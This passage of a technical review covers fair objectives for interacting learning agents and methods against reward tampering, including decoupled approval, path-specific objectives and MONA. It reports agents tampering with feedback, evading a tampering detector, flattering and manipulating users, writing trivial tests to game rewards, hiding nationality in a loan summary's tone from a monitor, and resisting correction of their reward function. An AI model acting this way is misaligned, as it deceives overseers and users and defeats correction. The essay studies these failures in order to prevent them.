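Pure payoff maximisation can fail to take over even when players have only partial information about each other. Heifetz and colleagues found this in an example where players overestimate or underestimate the return on their own actions and observe each other with noise. They report similar results when preferences are hidden in some of the interactions. Their companion paper, *The dynamic evolution of preferences* (2007), extends the approach to players who care about each other's payoffs.

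The partner of an FMTL learner never observes the learner's objective. It discovers that cooperation is worthwhile by trying out strategies and keeping those that earn it more reward. This takes time, which helps explain why selfish learning does better at short horizons. Until the partner has adjusted, a prosocial objective mostly just lowers its owner's reward. Developers therefore have less reason to choose a prosocial objective if their agents interact anonymously or meet each partner only briefly. Announcing the objective could speed up the partner's learning, but if partners act on announcements without checking them against behaviour, a developer can gain by announcing a fair agent and deploying a selfish one.

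### When the largest total, equal shares and the Nash solution differ

Developers who all choose prosocial objectives may still disagree about which outcome is best. This can happen when players gain unequally from cooperating, but not in the running example, where mutual cooperation produces the largest total payoff and splits it equally. McAvoy and colleagues tested a game in which each player gives up 1 by cooperating, but one player receives 2 from the other's cooperation while the other receives 5. Full cooperation leaves them with 1 and 4, so an FMTL learner that equates fairness with equal payoffs has an incentive to resist it.

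They replaced equality with a test that compares the players' payoffs with the payoffs they would get if they swapped strategies. Full cooperation counts as fair under this test, and more than 99% of runs reached it. But the test builds in a judgement that someone who favours equal shares could reject.

Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues (2021), in *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI*, examined this problem in a game where two agents each pick a plan. If both pick plan B, one gets 4 and the other gets 1. If both pick plan S, each gets 2. If they pick different plans, both get 0. They can also toss a coin that both observe.

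A welfare function is a rule for ranking outcomes. One that maximises the total chooses plan B, which yields 5 instead of 4. One that maximises the smaller payoff chooses plan S. The Nash bargaining solution maximises the product of the players' gains over what each would get without an agreement, which is 0 here. If they choose plan B with probability p, the product is

(2 + 2p)(2 − p) = 4 + 2p − 2p²,

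which is highest at p = 1/2. The Nash solution is therefore a fair coin toss, with average payoffs of 3 and 1.5.

Suppose the second player's developer records the same rewards in units a third as large, so every number triples. The plans now appear to give the players 4 and 3, or 2 and 6. The final column shows the payoffs converted back to the original units.

| Rule | Chance of plan B, original units | Chance of plan B after tripling | Payoffs after tripling, in original units |
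|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total | 100% | 0% | 2, 2 |
| Largest minimum | 0% | 80% | 3.6, 1.2 |
| Nash | 50% | 50% | 3, 1.5 |

Tripling one player's numbers also triples the Nash product at every p, so the best p stays the same. The other two rules give a different p, even though only the scale of that player's numbers has changed. This is a strong argument for using the Nash solution with agents trained by separate companies, whose reward scales may be unrelated.

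However, the Nash solution depends on what each player can get without an agreement, so it rewards bargaining power. If the first player could get 1 without an agreement, the solution would choose plan B 75% of the time and give the players 3.5 and 1.25. It also ignores how the sizes of the players' gains compare, which is a drawback if the gains share a common unit, as they may when both rewards are in money. Stastny and colleagues compared four standard welfare functions on five desirable properties and found that each lacked at least one, so both sides in a disagreement about what is fair can be reasonable.

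### Fair agents that fail to cooperate

Stastny and colleagues trained agents separately and then paired them, as would happen if two companies deployed agents without coordinating. They trained the agents with LOLA and with a version of approximate Markov tit-for-tat, which learns a cooperative policy that maximises a chosen welfare function and punishes partners that depart from it.

In the ordinary prisoner's dilemma and Coin Game, separately trained agents usually cooperated. In two games with unequal gains, they did slightly worse when they shared a welfare function and much worse when they did not. LOLA agents were not given a welfare function, but those from different training runs still often failed to coordinate in the plan-choosing game because the runs had settled on different plans.

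The other unequal game was a version of the Coin Game. The players could collect a shared coin together, which produced the largest total reward but favoured one of them, or a player could take a coin of its own colour alone. An inequity-averse welfare function lets the disadvantaged player occasionally take its own coin. Agents that maximised the total reward sometimes mistook this for defection and punished it.

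To address this, the researchers gave an agent a list of several acceptable welfare functions. If the partner's behaviour fits a different function from the agent's current one, the agent draws again from the list. If the partner appears to be defecting, the agent punishes it as before. The table shows scores in the unequal Coin Game, where 1 is the best possible result under at least one of the two functions and 0 is complete failure.

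| One player accepts | Other accepts largest total only | Other accepts inequity-averse only | Other accepts both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest total only | 0.82 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| Inequity-averse only | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.91 |

The mismatch led to a very low score in only one direction, 0.12 compared with 0.92 in the other. Each player was probably insisting on the rule that favoured itself in the low-scoring case, and on the rule that favoured its partner in the other. When either player in the low-scoring case became flexible, the score rose to 0.69 or 0.91, depending on which player changed.

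The method needs a short, hand-written list of welfare functions and accurate knowledge of the partner's rewards, which the partner may have reason to misreport. The researchers discarded some training runs, including tit-for-tat runs in the plan-choosing game that were meant to maximise the total but learned the equal outcome.

### The advantage of refusing to compromise

A flexible agent is exploitable because it accepts either welfare function, so if its partner accepts only one, they use that one. The next table applies this to the plan-choosing game, assuming that two flexible agents end up on each plan equally often.

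| | Second player is flexible | Second player insists on plan S |
|---|---|---|
| First player is flexible | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| First player insists on plan B | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

This is a game of Chicken. Each developer does best by insisting while the other gives way, and both get nothing if both insist. Observable preferences helped altruism in one of the earlier examples, but here they help whichever developer can first show that their agent will not compromise.

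Stastny and colleagues argue that no policy can avoid this trade-off completely. Suppose the first player follows its part of an equilibrium that leads to plan B, and the second follows its part of one that leads to plan S. The first can't average more than 2, because otherwise it could gain by deviating from the plan S equilibrium. Likewise, the second can't average more than 1. The pair can do better only if at least one policy stops being part of an equilibrium, which would give a partner something to gain by deviating. Developers could avoid the contest by agreeing on a welfare function before training, but they would then have to bargain over which one to use.

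## Decoupled approval: feedback the agent gains nothing by influencing

After choosing a fair objective, a developer still has to measure how well the agent meets it. An agent that can influence its evaluator may gain more by changing those measurements than by raising anyone's payoff.

Tampering means changing the feedback without doing the task better. In *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020) give the example of a personal assistant that trains on its user's satisfaction. The assistant could learn to be useful, but it could also nudge the user toward giving high ratings or toward preferences that are easier to satisfy. Their method, decoupled approval, aims to ensure that training never rewards tampering, though it doesn't prevent the agent from tampering.

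### Approval and corrupted feedback

At each step, the agent is in a situation s and takes an action a. It also sends the evaluator a query k, asking how good action k would be in that situation. The evaluator's answer, δ(s, k), is the approval. The training process receives δ(s, k) + c, where c is the corruption added by tampering or accident. *REALab*, a 2020 paper by several of the same researchers, set out this way of modelling the problem.

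Unlike an ordinary reward, approval takes an action's later consequences into account. In the running example, cooperating with a tit-for-tat partner lowers the agent's payoff by 1 in the current round but keeps the partner cooperating, so a well-informed evaluator should approve of it. Since approval already covers the future, the agent can maximise it one step at a time, with the discount factor γ set to 0, which is called myopic optimisation.

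The idea goes back to Paul Christiano, who in 2014 proposed approval-directed agents, which take the action their overseer would rate most highly. The safest way to collect those ratings would be to have the agent describe each action and wait for a score before acting, because an action cannot change a score that already exists. But the agent would then have to stop at every step, and Uesato and colleagues wanted similar protection without that delay.

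### The algorithm line by line

Their policy gradient version repeats five steps.

1. Observe the situation s.
2. Draw an action a from the policy, and independently draw a query k from the same policy.
3. Carry out a, but not k.
4. Ask the evaluator about k, and receive d = δ(s, k) + c. The action a may have changed c.
5. Change the policy's parameters by η d ∇ log π(k | s), where η is the step size.

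The last step makes the queried action more or less probable and gives no credit to the action the agent took. Setting k = a in step 2 would give an ordinary policy gradient method that trains on approval, so decoupling changes only one line of the algorithm. The two actions will sometimes be the same by chance, which does no harm as long as they are drawn independently.

### Why an equal boost cancels

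Suppose tampering adds the same amount to the feedback whatever the query is. Leaving out η, the average update in situation s is

E[ (δ(s, k) + c) ∇ log π(k | s) ] = E[ δ(s, k) ∇ log π(k | s) ] + E[ c ∇ log π(k | s) ].

The first term on the right is the update that uncorrupted approval would produce. The second term is zero, for these reasons:

1. The corruption c depends on the action a but not on the query k. Since the agent draws a and k independently, the second term equals E[c] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].
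2. The gradient of a logarithm is ∇ log π = ∇π / π. Averaging over queries multiplies each one by its probability π, which cancels the π underneath and leaves the sum of ∇π(k | s) over all queries.
3. That sum is the gradient of the total probability. The total is always 1, so its gradient is 0.

In ordinary approval training, the first of these steps fails. The agent asks for feedback on the same action it takes, so when an action corrupts the feedback, the update credits that same action.

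The proof works for a boost of any size, and the evaluator doesn't need to recognise tampering. This matters for more capable agents, which may find forms of tampering that nobody anticipated. But the result concerns only the average update and doesn't guarantee that training will find the best policy.

### Working or tampering

In this example, an agent has two actions, working and tampering. The evaluator gives working an approval of 1 and tampering an approval of 0, but tampering adds 10 to any feedback that arrives on that step. The agent initially chooses each action with probability 0.5. The table shows the feedback for each combination of action and query.

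| | Query about working | Query about tampering |
|---|---|---|
| Agent works | 1 | 0 |
| Agent tampers | 11 | 10 |
| Average | 6 | 5 |

Ordinary approval training uses only the two cases in which the query matches the action. The feedback in those cases is 1 for working and 10 for tampering, so training reinforces tampering. Decoupled training uses all four cases, which give 6 for working and 5 for tampering. This 1-point gap matches the gap in the evaluator's opinion of the two actions.

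Uesato and colleagues ran a version of this problem 100 times with random starting preferences. In 95 runs, the decoupled agent favoured working more than 80% of the time. The ordinary approval agent never did. When the decoupled agent failed, it had started with such a strong preference for tampering that it hardly ever tried working.

The boost from tampering cancels only on average, so individual updates become noisier. Suppose a single parameter sets the odds of tampering, and the designer subtracts the average feedback of 5.5 to reduce the noise. With a step size of 1, the average update is −0.25, which is in the right direction, but the standard deviation is 2.5, and half of the updates point the wrong way. The agent needs about 100 answers before the typical error in their average update falls to 0.25. If tampering added 100 instead of 10, it would need about 10,000. The noise fades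 as the agent stops tampering, but early training could be slow.

### When tampering favours itself

The result depends on tampering raising all feedback equally. Suppose instead that tampering adds 10 only to feedback about tampering, and let p be the probability that the agent tampers. Then a query about working always gets 1, and a query about tampering gets 10p on average. The table compares this targeted boost with the earlier equal boost.

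| Probability of tampering | Equal boost: working | Equal boost: tampering | Targeted boost: working | Targeted boost: tampering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| 0.9 | 10 | 9 | 1 | 9 |

Under the targeted boost, training reinforces tampering once its probability exceeds 0.1. Below that, decoupling still helps, because in ordinary approval training tampering would receive feedback of 10 and working would receive 1, however rarely the agent tampered. In general, if the evaluator prefers working by g points and tampering raises feedback about tampering by b points more than feedback about working, the threshold is g/b. A boost of 100 would lower it to 0.01.

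Uesato and colleagues call such actions "self-aggrandizing" and accept that the assumption of an equal boost is too strong for many real settings. They suspect that decoupled approval can still avoid tampering if the agent is unlikely enough to choose these actions, but leave the proof to later work. The example suggests why that might be true and why it would depend on where training starts.

Their personal assistant could tamper in both ways. Putting the user in a generous mood raises every rating, so the effect mostly cancels out. Persuading the user that a particular act is good doesn't cancel out, because persuasion is usually about something specific and so tends to raise some ratings more than others. If the assistant argues well for a poor investment, for example, the user thinks better of that recommendation but has no reason to think better of an honest warning about its risks.

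Persuasion can also last. The threshold of 0.1 assumes that the boost disappears after each step, so feedback about tampering is inflated only when the agent has just tampered. If the evaluator stays convinced, later queries about tampering get feedback of 10, compared with 1 for working, whatever the agent is doing. An agent that starts with a 5% chance of tampering is then protected only until it first succeeds in tampering, which would take 20 steps on average.

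One remedy is to send the queries to someone who has not been exposed to the agent's actions. This resembles a counterfactual oracle, a question-answering system that is never trained on an answer its supervisor has read. Kumar, Uesato and colleagues described decoupled approval as closely related to these systems when they announced their work. But the separation has to be thorough, since an evaluator who hears the agent's arguments second-hand may still be persuaded by them.

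### The REALab experiment

Uesato and colleagues tested the algorithm in *REALab* (2020), a simulated 3D world where the distance between two blocks encodes the number the agent trains on as feedback. An agent that pushes or throws a block changes its own feedback. Moving one block affects only the next step, while moving the other affects every later step.

In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door that has a large apple worth 10 behind it. Taking the large apple ends the episode, so the agent should collect the small ones first.

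The approval came from a simulated evaluator, a neural network that had already learned the task from the true rewards. It did not try to penalise tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the feedback the agent received ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. They averaged the results over two seeds.

| Training | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
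| Standard reward, many steps ahead | 78% | 1.0 |
| Approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Reference agent with uncorrupted rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

The reference agent had nothing to gain from the blocks, so its 6% tampering rate probably reflects accidents. The decoupled agent tampered no more often.

Most of the improvement over standard training came from switching to approval with myopic optimization, before any decoupling. That switch cut tampering from 78% to 18%. It also gave the agent feedback that already reflected how to do the task, so the rise in return from 1.0 to 13.4 can't be attributed to reduced tampering alone.

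The comparison between 18% and 6% is cleaner, because both agents had the same evaluator and the same underlying learning method. Their tampering rates varied by less than 3 percentage points between seeds, so the drop is probably real, although two seeds is a very small sample. The difference in return is too small to mean much.

The agents' behaviour helps explain these numbers. The approval agent without decoupling collected apples until it came across a block, threw the block to get high feedback, and then went back to the apples. The decoupled agent ignored the blocks. Myopic optimization had removed the non-decoupled agent's incentive to look for blocks, but not its incentive to use one within reach. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) likewise notes that an agent with no credit for later feedback can still gain by misleading whoever approves its current action.

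Decoupling made no clear difference in a second task, where the agent had to collect good objects and avoid bad ones. The researchers had trained the evaluator to disapprove of tampering. Policy gradient agents tampered in 1% of episodes with or without decoupling, and their returns were 13.7 with it and 14.4 without it. If the evaluator can recognise tampering, ordinary approval may be enough.

The researchers also generated 1,000 small random problems, each with ten situations and four actions, in which the corruption was larger than the rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of what the evaluator's own policy would have earned. Decoupled approval succeeded on all 1,000 problems, and ordinary approval succeeded on 35% of them. These problems satisfied the equal-boost assumption, so the results confirm the theorem but don't show what happens when the assumption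 fails. The 3D world may not satisfy the assumption exactly, which makes the result there a little more informative.

### Q-learning needs a correction

Q-learning keeps a running estimate of each action's value and usually picks the action with the highest estimate. Uesato and colleagues built a decoupled version that updates the estimate for the queried action. They found that drawing the action and the query independently was not enough.

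The estimates carry over from earlier stages of training, when the agent may have behaved differently. For example, with the equal boost of 10, the agent might tamper 90% of the time in the first half of training and 10% in the second. Queries come from the same policy, so it would also ask about tampering at those rates.

| | First half: average feedback | Second half: average feedback | Average over all queries |
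|---|---|---|---|
| Query about working | 10 | 2 | 2.8 |
| Query about tampering | 9 | 1 | 8.2 |

Working scores 1 higher than tampering in each half, but tampering looks far better overall because most queries about it came from the period when the agent was tampering a lot and all feedback was high.

The paper corrects for this by making each update larger when the query was less probable. Both halves then count equally, and the averages return to 6 for working and 5 for tampering. The policy gradient version needs no separate correction, because ∇ log π already divides by the query's probability.

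In the simple two-action problem, the corrected version favoured working more than 80% of the time in 98 of 100 runs. Without the correction, it did so in 15 runs, and ordinary approval Q-learning never did. The methods ranked in the same order in the 3D apple task.

| Q-learning version | Episodes with tampering | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| Approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Decoupled approval without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
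| Decoupled approval with the correction | 12% | 11.9 |

Even the corrected version tampered twice as often as the reference agent. Uesato and colleagues suggest that the correction may work less well when a neural network estimates the values. An algorithm can therefore reintroduce an incentive to tamper even if its designer draws every query independently.

### Why a tampering detector failed

A more obvious approach is to detect tampering and punish it. Uesato and colleagues trained a neural network to detect tampering, using labelled examples of agents that did and didn't tamper. They then trained a new agent on the standard reward minus a penalty that grew with the detector's estimated probability of tampering. The episode ended if that probability exceeded 0.5.

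The detector looked reliable beforehand. In tests on a standard agent it had not seen in training, it caught every episode with tampering. It also never stopped the reference agent by mistake. Adding the penalty to the reference agent's training reduced accidental tampering from 6% to 2%.

But the agent that trained against the detector learned to get around it. It alternated between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time instead of moving one a long way. It tampered in 84% of episodes and had an average return of 1.2, about the same as with no detector. In 46% of episodes, it tampered without setting off the detector.

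A detector that catches every past agent may miss one whose training rewards it for escaping detection. If the agent tampers openly at first and later learns to hide it, the developer may see the alarms stop and wrongly conclude that the tampering has stopped.

Uesato and colleagues recommend combining detectors with decoupled approval. The detector discourages tampering it can recognise, and decoupling avoids rewarding tampering the detector misses. A developer can instead keep the detector out of training and use it only to decide whether to deploy the finished agent, so training doesn't teach the agent to evade it.

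### What decoupled approval costs

The evaluator has to judge actions the agent did not take. Someone watching a delivery robot turn left can see where it ends up, but if they are asked about turning right, they have to imagine the result. Decoupling therefore makes approval harder to give when the consequences are unclear.

The evaluator also needs foresight. With myopic optimization, the agent can learn a long-term plan only if the evaluator approves of each step. In the running example, an evaluator who looks only at the current round will prefer defection, so the agent will learn to defect and never discover for itself that returning cooperation brings more reward over later rounds. The theorem assumes accurate approval. In the experiments, this approval came from an evaluator trained on the true rewards, and a real project would not normally have such an evaluator.

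The best advice depends on what the agent can do, so even an evaluator who understands the task perfectly may give poor feedback. The evaluator might approve of unlocking the door because an expert would then collect the large apple, but a clumsy agent might do better to stay with the small ones. Ideally, approval would track the agent's abilities as they improved, but Uesato and colleagues point out that people may find it unnatural to give feedback this way.

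The number of queries is another obstacle. The decoupled agents in the 3D world trained for about 100 million steps. At ten seconds per step, a person would need about 32 years of nonstop work to judge them all. The researchers were not trying to be efficient, and they cite other approval-based methods that trained agents to play simple video games with less than 15 minutes of human feedback, though those methods did not have to average out the extra noise from decoupling.

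Asking about larger actions would reduce the number of queries, and "move to the next room" is easier to judge than a small motor movement. But a larger action leaves more room for tampering, since one instruction can set off a long series of steps that ends up changing the feedback. Myopic optimization alone gives little protection against this, which is one of the researchers' arguments for decoupling.

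### Language models

There is no known published test of decoupled approval with language models, including from 2025 and 2026. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) reports the nearest experiment, which trained two small open models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, judging whether film reviews were positive, and summarising news articles. The models graded their own answers in both of these versions of the training. In one, that grade was the reward, while in the other, the reward came from an outside measure of accuracy.

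When its own grades counted as reward, Llama learned to give its summaries nearly full marks, with an average reward of about 0.95. Their actual score was about 0.05, compared with about 0.20 for a model with an external reward and no self-grading. The gap between grade and actual score reached 0.92, but it was still about 0.55 when the grades did not count, so part of the inflation was overconfidence. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic while keeping an accuracy of 0.75, so a model can tamper with its reward and still do much of the task.

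Africa and Ting call the second arrangement decoupling, but it solves an easier problem than decoupled approval does. They had an outside measure of accuracy that the model could not influence, and they used it in place of the model's grades. Decoupled approval is for cases where no such measure exists and the agent can influence all the feedback.

A chatbot could easily draw a separate query by writing a second reply to the same message, which the user would rate instead of the first. If the first reply flattered the user into a good mood, the boost to the second reply's rating would cancel out on average. But the user has to read the second reply to rate it, so any flattery or misleading argument in that reply directly affects its own rating. The corruption then depends on the query, so the proof no longer applies.

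The method suits software agents better, because an evaluator can read a command without running it. Suppose a command changes the file that stores the agent's scores. If it adds 10 to every score, the boost cancels, as in the two-action example. If it changes the grading rules so that commands like it get higher marks, it is self-aggrandizing, and training may reinforce it. A useful test would include both kinds of command and vary how often the model tries them at the start.

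## Removing credit for influence over an evaluator that learns

Decoupled approval cancels a boost that raises all feedback equally, but it does not cancel lasting persuasion. Evaluators also learn. For example, a user gets used to a certain tone, and a company retrains its reward model (the network that predicts human ratings) on recent conversations. A learning-aware agent can therefore shape such an evaluator as it would any other learner.

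### Where the incentive enters

In a simple example, an assistant gives either honest or flattering replies. Its user initially rates honest replies at 1 and flattering ones at 0.8. After each week, the rating for flattering replies rises by 0.5 times the share of that week's replies that were flattering.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always honest | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 3.0 |
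| Always flattering | 0.8 | 1.3 | 1.8 | 3.9 |

Training on only the current week's ratings favours honesty in week 1, but training on the three-week total favours flattery, because the total includes ratings given after the user has changed. The same mechanism leads a meta-game agent to shape its partner, and it doesn't require a model of how the user learns.

The incentive can also enter through a derivative, as in LOLA. Write θ for the agent's parameters, φ for the evaluator's, and V(θ, φ) for the expected feedback. If the agent looks ahead to the evaluator's next update Δφ, it maximises V(θ, φ + Δφ), and its gradient is

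∇θV + (∇θΔφ)ᵀ ∇φV.

The second term is LOLA's shaping term with the evaluator in the partner's place. In the example, suppose 30% of replies are flattering. The user's next rating for flattery is then 0.95, so the first term is −0.05, which favours honesty. Flattery raises its own rating at a rate of 0.5, and that rating applies to 30% of replies, so the second term is 0.5 × 0.3 = +0.15, which outweighs the first.

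Language models have learned to exploit users' feedback. In 2024, Williams and colleagues reported in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* that models trained on ratings from simulated users learned to manipulate them. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the models learned to target those users and behave normally with the rest. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said that several changes, including a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check.

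However, flattery doesn't always depend on changing the user. If the user had rated flattering replies at 1.1 from the start, training on a single week would have favoured them too. The remedies below remove the reward for changing an evaluator, but they don't correct an evaluator who already prefers the wrong thing.

### Blocking the derivative and ending credit early

The simplest remedy applies to agents that differentiate through the evaluator's update. The designer treats Δφ as a constant in the training code, which deletes the second term and takes one line in most machine learning libraries. LOLA without its shaping term is close to an ordinary naive learner, so the effect on shaping is easy to predict. But blocking the derivative has no effect on an agent that learns from total reward over several updates, because that agent never computes the derivative.

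For such an agent, the designer can end credit at each evaluator update, as if the episode stopped there. If the evaluator is updated between weeks 1 and 2, a reply in week 1 gets no credit for ratings in week 2. This is easy when the evaluator is a reward model that the company retrains on a known date. But a human evaluator changes during a conversation, so there is no clear point at which to end credit.

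Removing this credit also removes the reward for good long-term effects. An assistant that spends a week teaching its user a better method may get lower ratings that week and higher ones later, but the teaching would get no credit for the later ratings in training.

Both remedies remove the reason to change the evaluator, but the evaluator may change anyway. Suppose the assistant adjusts its share of flattering replies each week by the gap between that week's ratings of flattering and other replies. If the share starts at 10%, the assistant stops flattering after one week. If it starts at 30%, it falls to 5% by week 3, but by then the user rates both kinds of reply equally. The remaining flattery keeps raising the user's rating of such replies, and by week 10 every reply is flattering. The assistant followed a taste that its early replies had created, even though no update gave it credit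 for influencing the user.

### Hidden incentives and exchanging environments

Other parts of a training system can restore the credit that a designer has removed. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) tested this in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* with a prisoner's dilemma in which an agent plays against its own previous action.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
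| Defected last time | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last time | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the current reward by 0.5 and raises the next one by 1. The discount factor is 0, so the agent should defect every time. Cooperation counts as a failure here because it means the agent is giving up reward now to improve its own future situation.

Ordinary policy gradient agents almost always defected. The researchers added population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%. Each agent still learned only from its current reward, but in large populations the agents often ended up cooperating. Agents that cooperate tend to have cooperated on the previous step too, so they earn more than defectors and population-based training copies them.

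This happened even when the outer loop acted after every step, so a longer horizon can't fully explain it. To separate the causes, Krueger and colleagues replaced the population with an outer policy gradient that maximised reward summed over a number of steps, which produced cooperation only when the sum covered more than one step. They also tried Q-learning with no outer loop and a discount factor of 0, and in three of five runs the agent cooperated 80–90% of the time. An agent that repeats its actions mostly receives −0.5 for defecting and 0 for cooperating, so its estimates mix up the effect of the current action with that of the previous one.

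A developer could add an outer loop like this without noticing. In the example of the flattering assistant, a company might cut off credit at the end of each week but choose between versions of the assistant by their ratings over three months. This would favour versions that had changed their users.

Krueger and colleagues address this by rotating the learners through copies of the environment. An assistant that moved to a new user every week would take the loss from flattering the first user, while the next assistant would receive the higher ratings. In the prisoner's dilemma, rotation reduced cooperation to near the level of agents without an outer loop, although small populations with very frequent selection still cooperated up to 20% of the time.

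Rotation worked less well in a simulated news service, where users become more interested in any topic they see and use the service more when its recommendations suit them. Population-based training made the recommendations more accurate and made users' interests change faster and further. Among systems with accuracy above 60%, it caused more change at the same level of accuracy. Rotating the systems did not solve the problem. Real users are also hard to rotate, because an assistant is more useful when it knows its user and because users influence each other.

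### Scoring by the evaluator as it is now

Another option is to let the agent plan far ahead but score the whole plan with today's evaluator. In the flattery example, the assistant would score all three weeks with the week 1 ratings. Flattery would earn 2.4 and honesty 3, so the assistant would gain nothing by changing the user.

In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimization and credit the idea to Jürgen Schmidhuber. An ordinary agent maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₜ), where Sₜ is the state at time t and Θₜ is the reward function in force at that time. The modified agent, deciding at time k, maximises the sum of R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

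But this agent may still have an incentive to influence its future reward function, because that function will determine its future actions. Everitt and colleagues illustrate the problem with a small grid world. The agent should gather diamonds, but its initial reward function mistakenly favours rocks. Passing the user corrects the mistake, and stepping on certain tiles directly changes the reward for rocks or diamonds.

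| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | Changes the reward function to favour both, then gathers rocks and diamonds |
| Scores with the current function and plans for later changes to it | Avoids the user and gathers rocks |
| Scores with the current function and plans as if it will never change | Does not avoid the user, gets corrected and gathers diamonds |

The second agent protects its reward function, so it resists correction. The third has no reason to change the function or to protect it. Everitt and colleagues suggest that Q-learning may naturally resemble the third agent, while some versions of SARSA, a related method that learns from the actions the agent goes on to take, may resemble the second. A designer who doesn't consider the difference could therefore build either kind of agent.

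The argument for the third agent assumes that the reward function evaluates the state of the world and not itself, and that it is private, meaning that it does not directly affect anything else. Privacy is doubtful among agents that watch each other. Everitt and colleagues note that an agent whose reward function is visible may want to change it to convince others that it will cooperate. Such a commitment would help a shaping agent in a prisoner's dilemma.

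The method also requires a current evaluator that can judge imagined futures. A reward model can score thousands of simulated conversations, but a person can't. The agent uses the evaluator as it is at each decision, so the method doesn't prevent the slow drift in the flattery example. If the user's taste has shifted by week 4, the agent will plan with the shifted taste.

A permanently fixed evaluator would prevent that drift. An assistant that starts with 30% flattery and always uses the week 1 ratings stops flattering within two weeks. But the user could then never correct a mistake in the original ratings. As a compromise, Everitt and colleagues describe scoring the agent with the reward function that would have resulted if it had followed a fixed, safe policy. The agent can benefit from the user's corrections without gaining from changes that it caused. But the agent has to predict what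 the user would have come to want under the safe policy, and it may ignore a real correction that it thinks the user would not have made in that case.

### Path-specific objectives

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) turned this counterfactual into a general method. The designer first marks part of the world as "delicate", meaning hard to write a reward for and easy to manipulate. A person's preferences are the standard example. The agent then maximises only the effects of its actions that do not pass through the delicate part.

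To calculate this, the designer picks a default action or policy and works out how the delicate part would develop under it. The agent's reward is the return its real action would produce if the delicate part developed that way. For the flattering assistant, the default might be to be honest for a week. The reward for flattery in later weeks would still be 0.8, because the user would not have developed a taste for it.

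In one of the paper's examples, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. A long path gives a reward of 1 and a short path gives 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person in and takes the short path. An agent that calculates its reward as if the person had stayed on the path takes the long one. If the person falls in for some other reason, this agent takes the short path. The method therefore removes the incentive to push without making the agent ignore what has happened.

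This responsiveness has a drawback. When the agent had a 10% chance of acting at random, it sometimes pushed the person by accident and then used the open path. An assistant that changed its user by accident could likewise exploit the change.

Farquhar and colleagues show that several earlier methods approximate the same calculation. The methods differ mostly in the default they choose for the delicate part. Current-reward-function optimization holds that part fixed, decoupled approval lets it follow the agent's own policy but draws a separate action, and rotation replaces it with another learner's environment.

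They tested three defaults in a version of Krueger and colleagues' news simulation, treating users' interests as delicate and their loyalty to the service as something the system could try to influence. In 100 runs of each method, all three defaults reduced the change in interests without meaningfully harming accuracy, and they added less than 15% to training time. Rotation slowed the change at first but increased it later. It made the recommendations more accurate, and in this simulation accurate systems show users more of what they already like, which strengthens their interests.

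However, interests still changed under every method, and changed somewhat even when the system recommended articles at random. Farquhar and colleagues therefore add a third condition, stability, which requires that unintended influence be unlikely to do harm. They think political views may be fairly stable, since people hear many competing messages. The user in the flattery example does not meet this condition, because a small amount of accidental flattery is enough to start a lasting change.

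The method also requires comparing what a user came to want with what the same user would have wanted under the default, and nobody can observe both. Beyond a single step, experiments can't identify these effects without further assumptions. The researchers had a simulator that could calculate both, but a company would need a good model of how its users change, and errors in that model would cause errors in the reward.

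### MONA: one step of credit and a far-sighted overseer

Three years later, with different co-authors, Farquhar and colleagues published a simpler method called MONA, short for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". The agent chooses the action a that maximises

rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a),

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is an overseer's estimate of how much the action improves future prospects. Reward from later steps never enters, so any long-term planning has to come from the overseer, as with decoupled approval.

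This targets what they call multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent gets a high reward for unwanted behaviour through several steps that wouldn't work alone. The overseer only has to see no merit in the preparatory step, even if it doesn't recognise the hack. The researchers prove that the agent has an incentive to control the current state and the current approval, but not any later state or reward, so it has no reason to prepare the overseer for a later action.

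They tested the method in three environments.

In one MONA experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model received a programming problem, wrote ten tests for it and then wrote code. Another model graded the tests on whether they were valid and correct, but not on how much of the problem they covered. The reward for the code was the share of the ten tests that the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write trivial tests that poor code could pass. MONA gave the test-writing step no credit for the later score. Over ten runs of each method, the MONA models earned less training reward but wrote better code, as measured by separate high-quality tests.

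The model was already good at such problems, so the researchers first had to weaken it by telling it to act as a bad programmer. This instruction may have changed which strategies it explored.

**Reviewing loans.** The model summarised a loan application without mentioning the applicant's nationality, then approved or rejected the loan using only its summary. A monitor penalised any reference to nationality. In the artificial data, nationality predicted the right answer every time and the applicant's finances only 70% of the time. Ordinary training produced scores that the model could not have reached without using nationality, but the monitor penalised almost nothing. The model had learned to convey nationality through the tone of the summary. For one teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, the summary was favourable if she was Welsh and doubtful if she was English.

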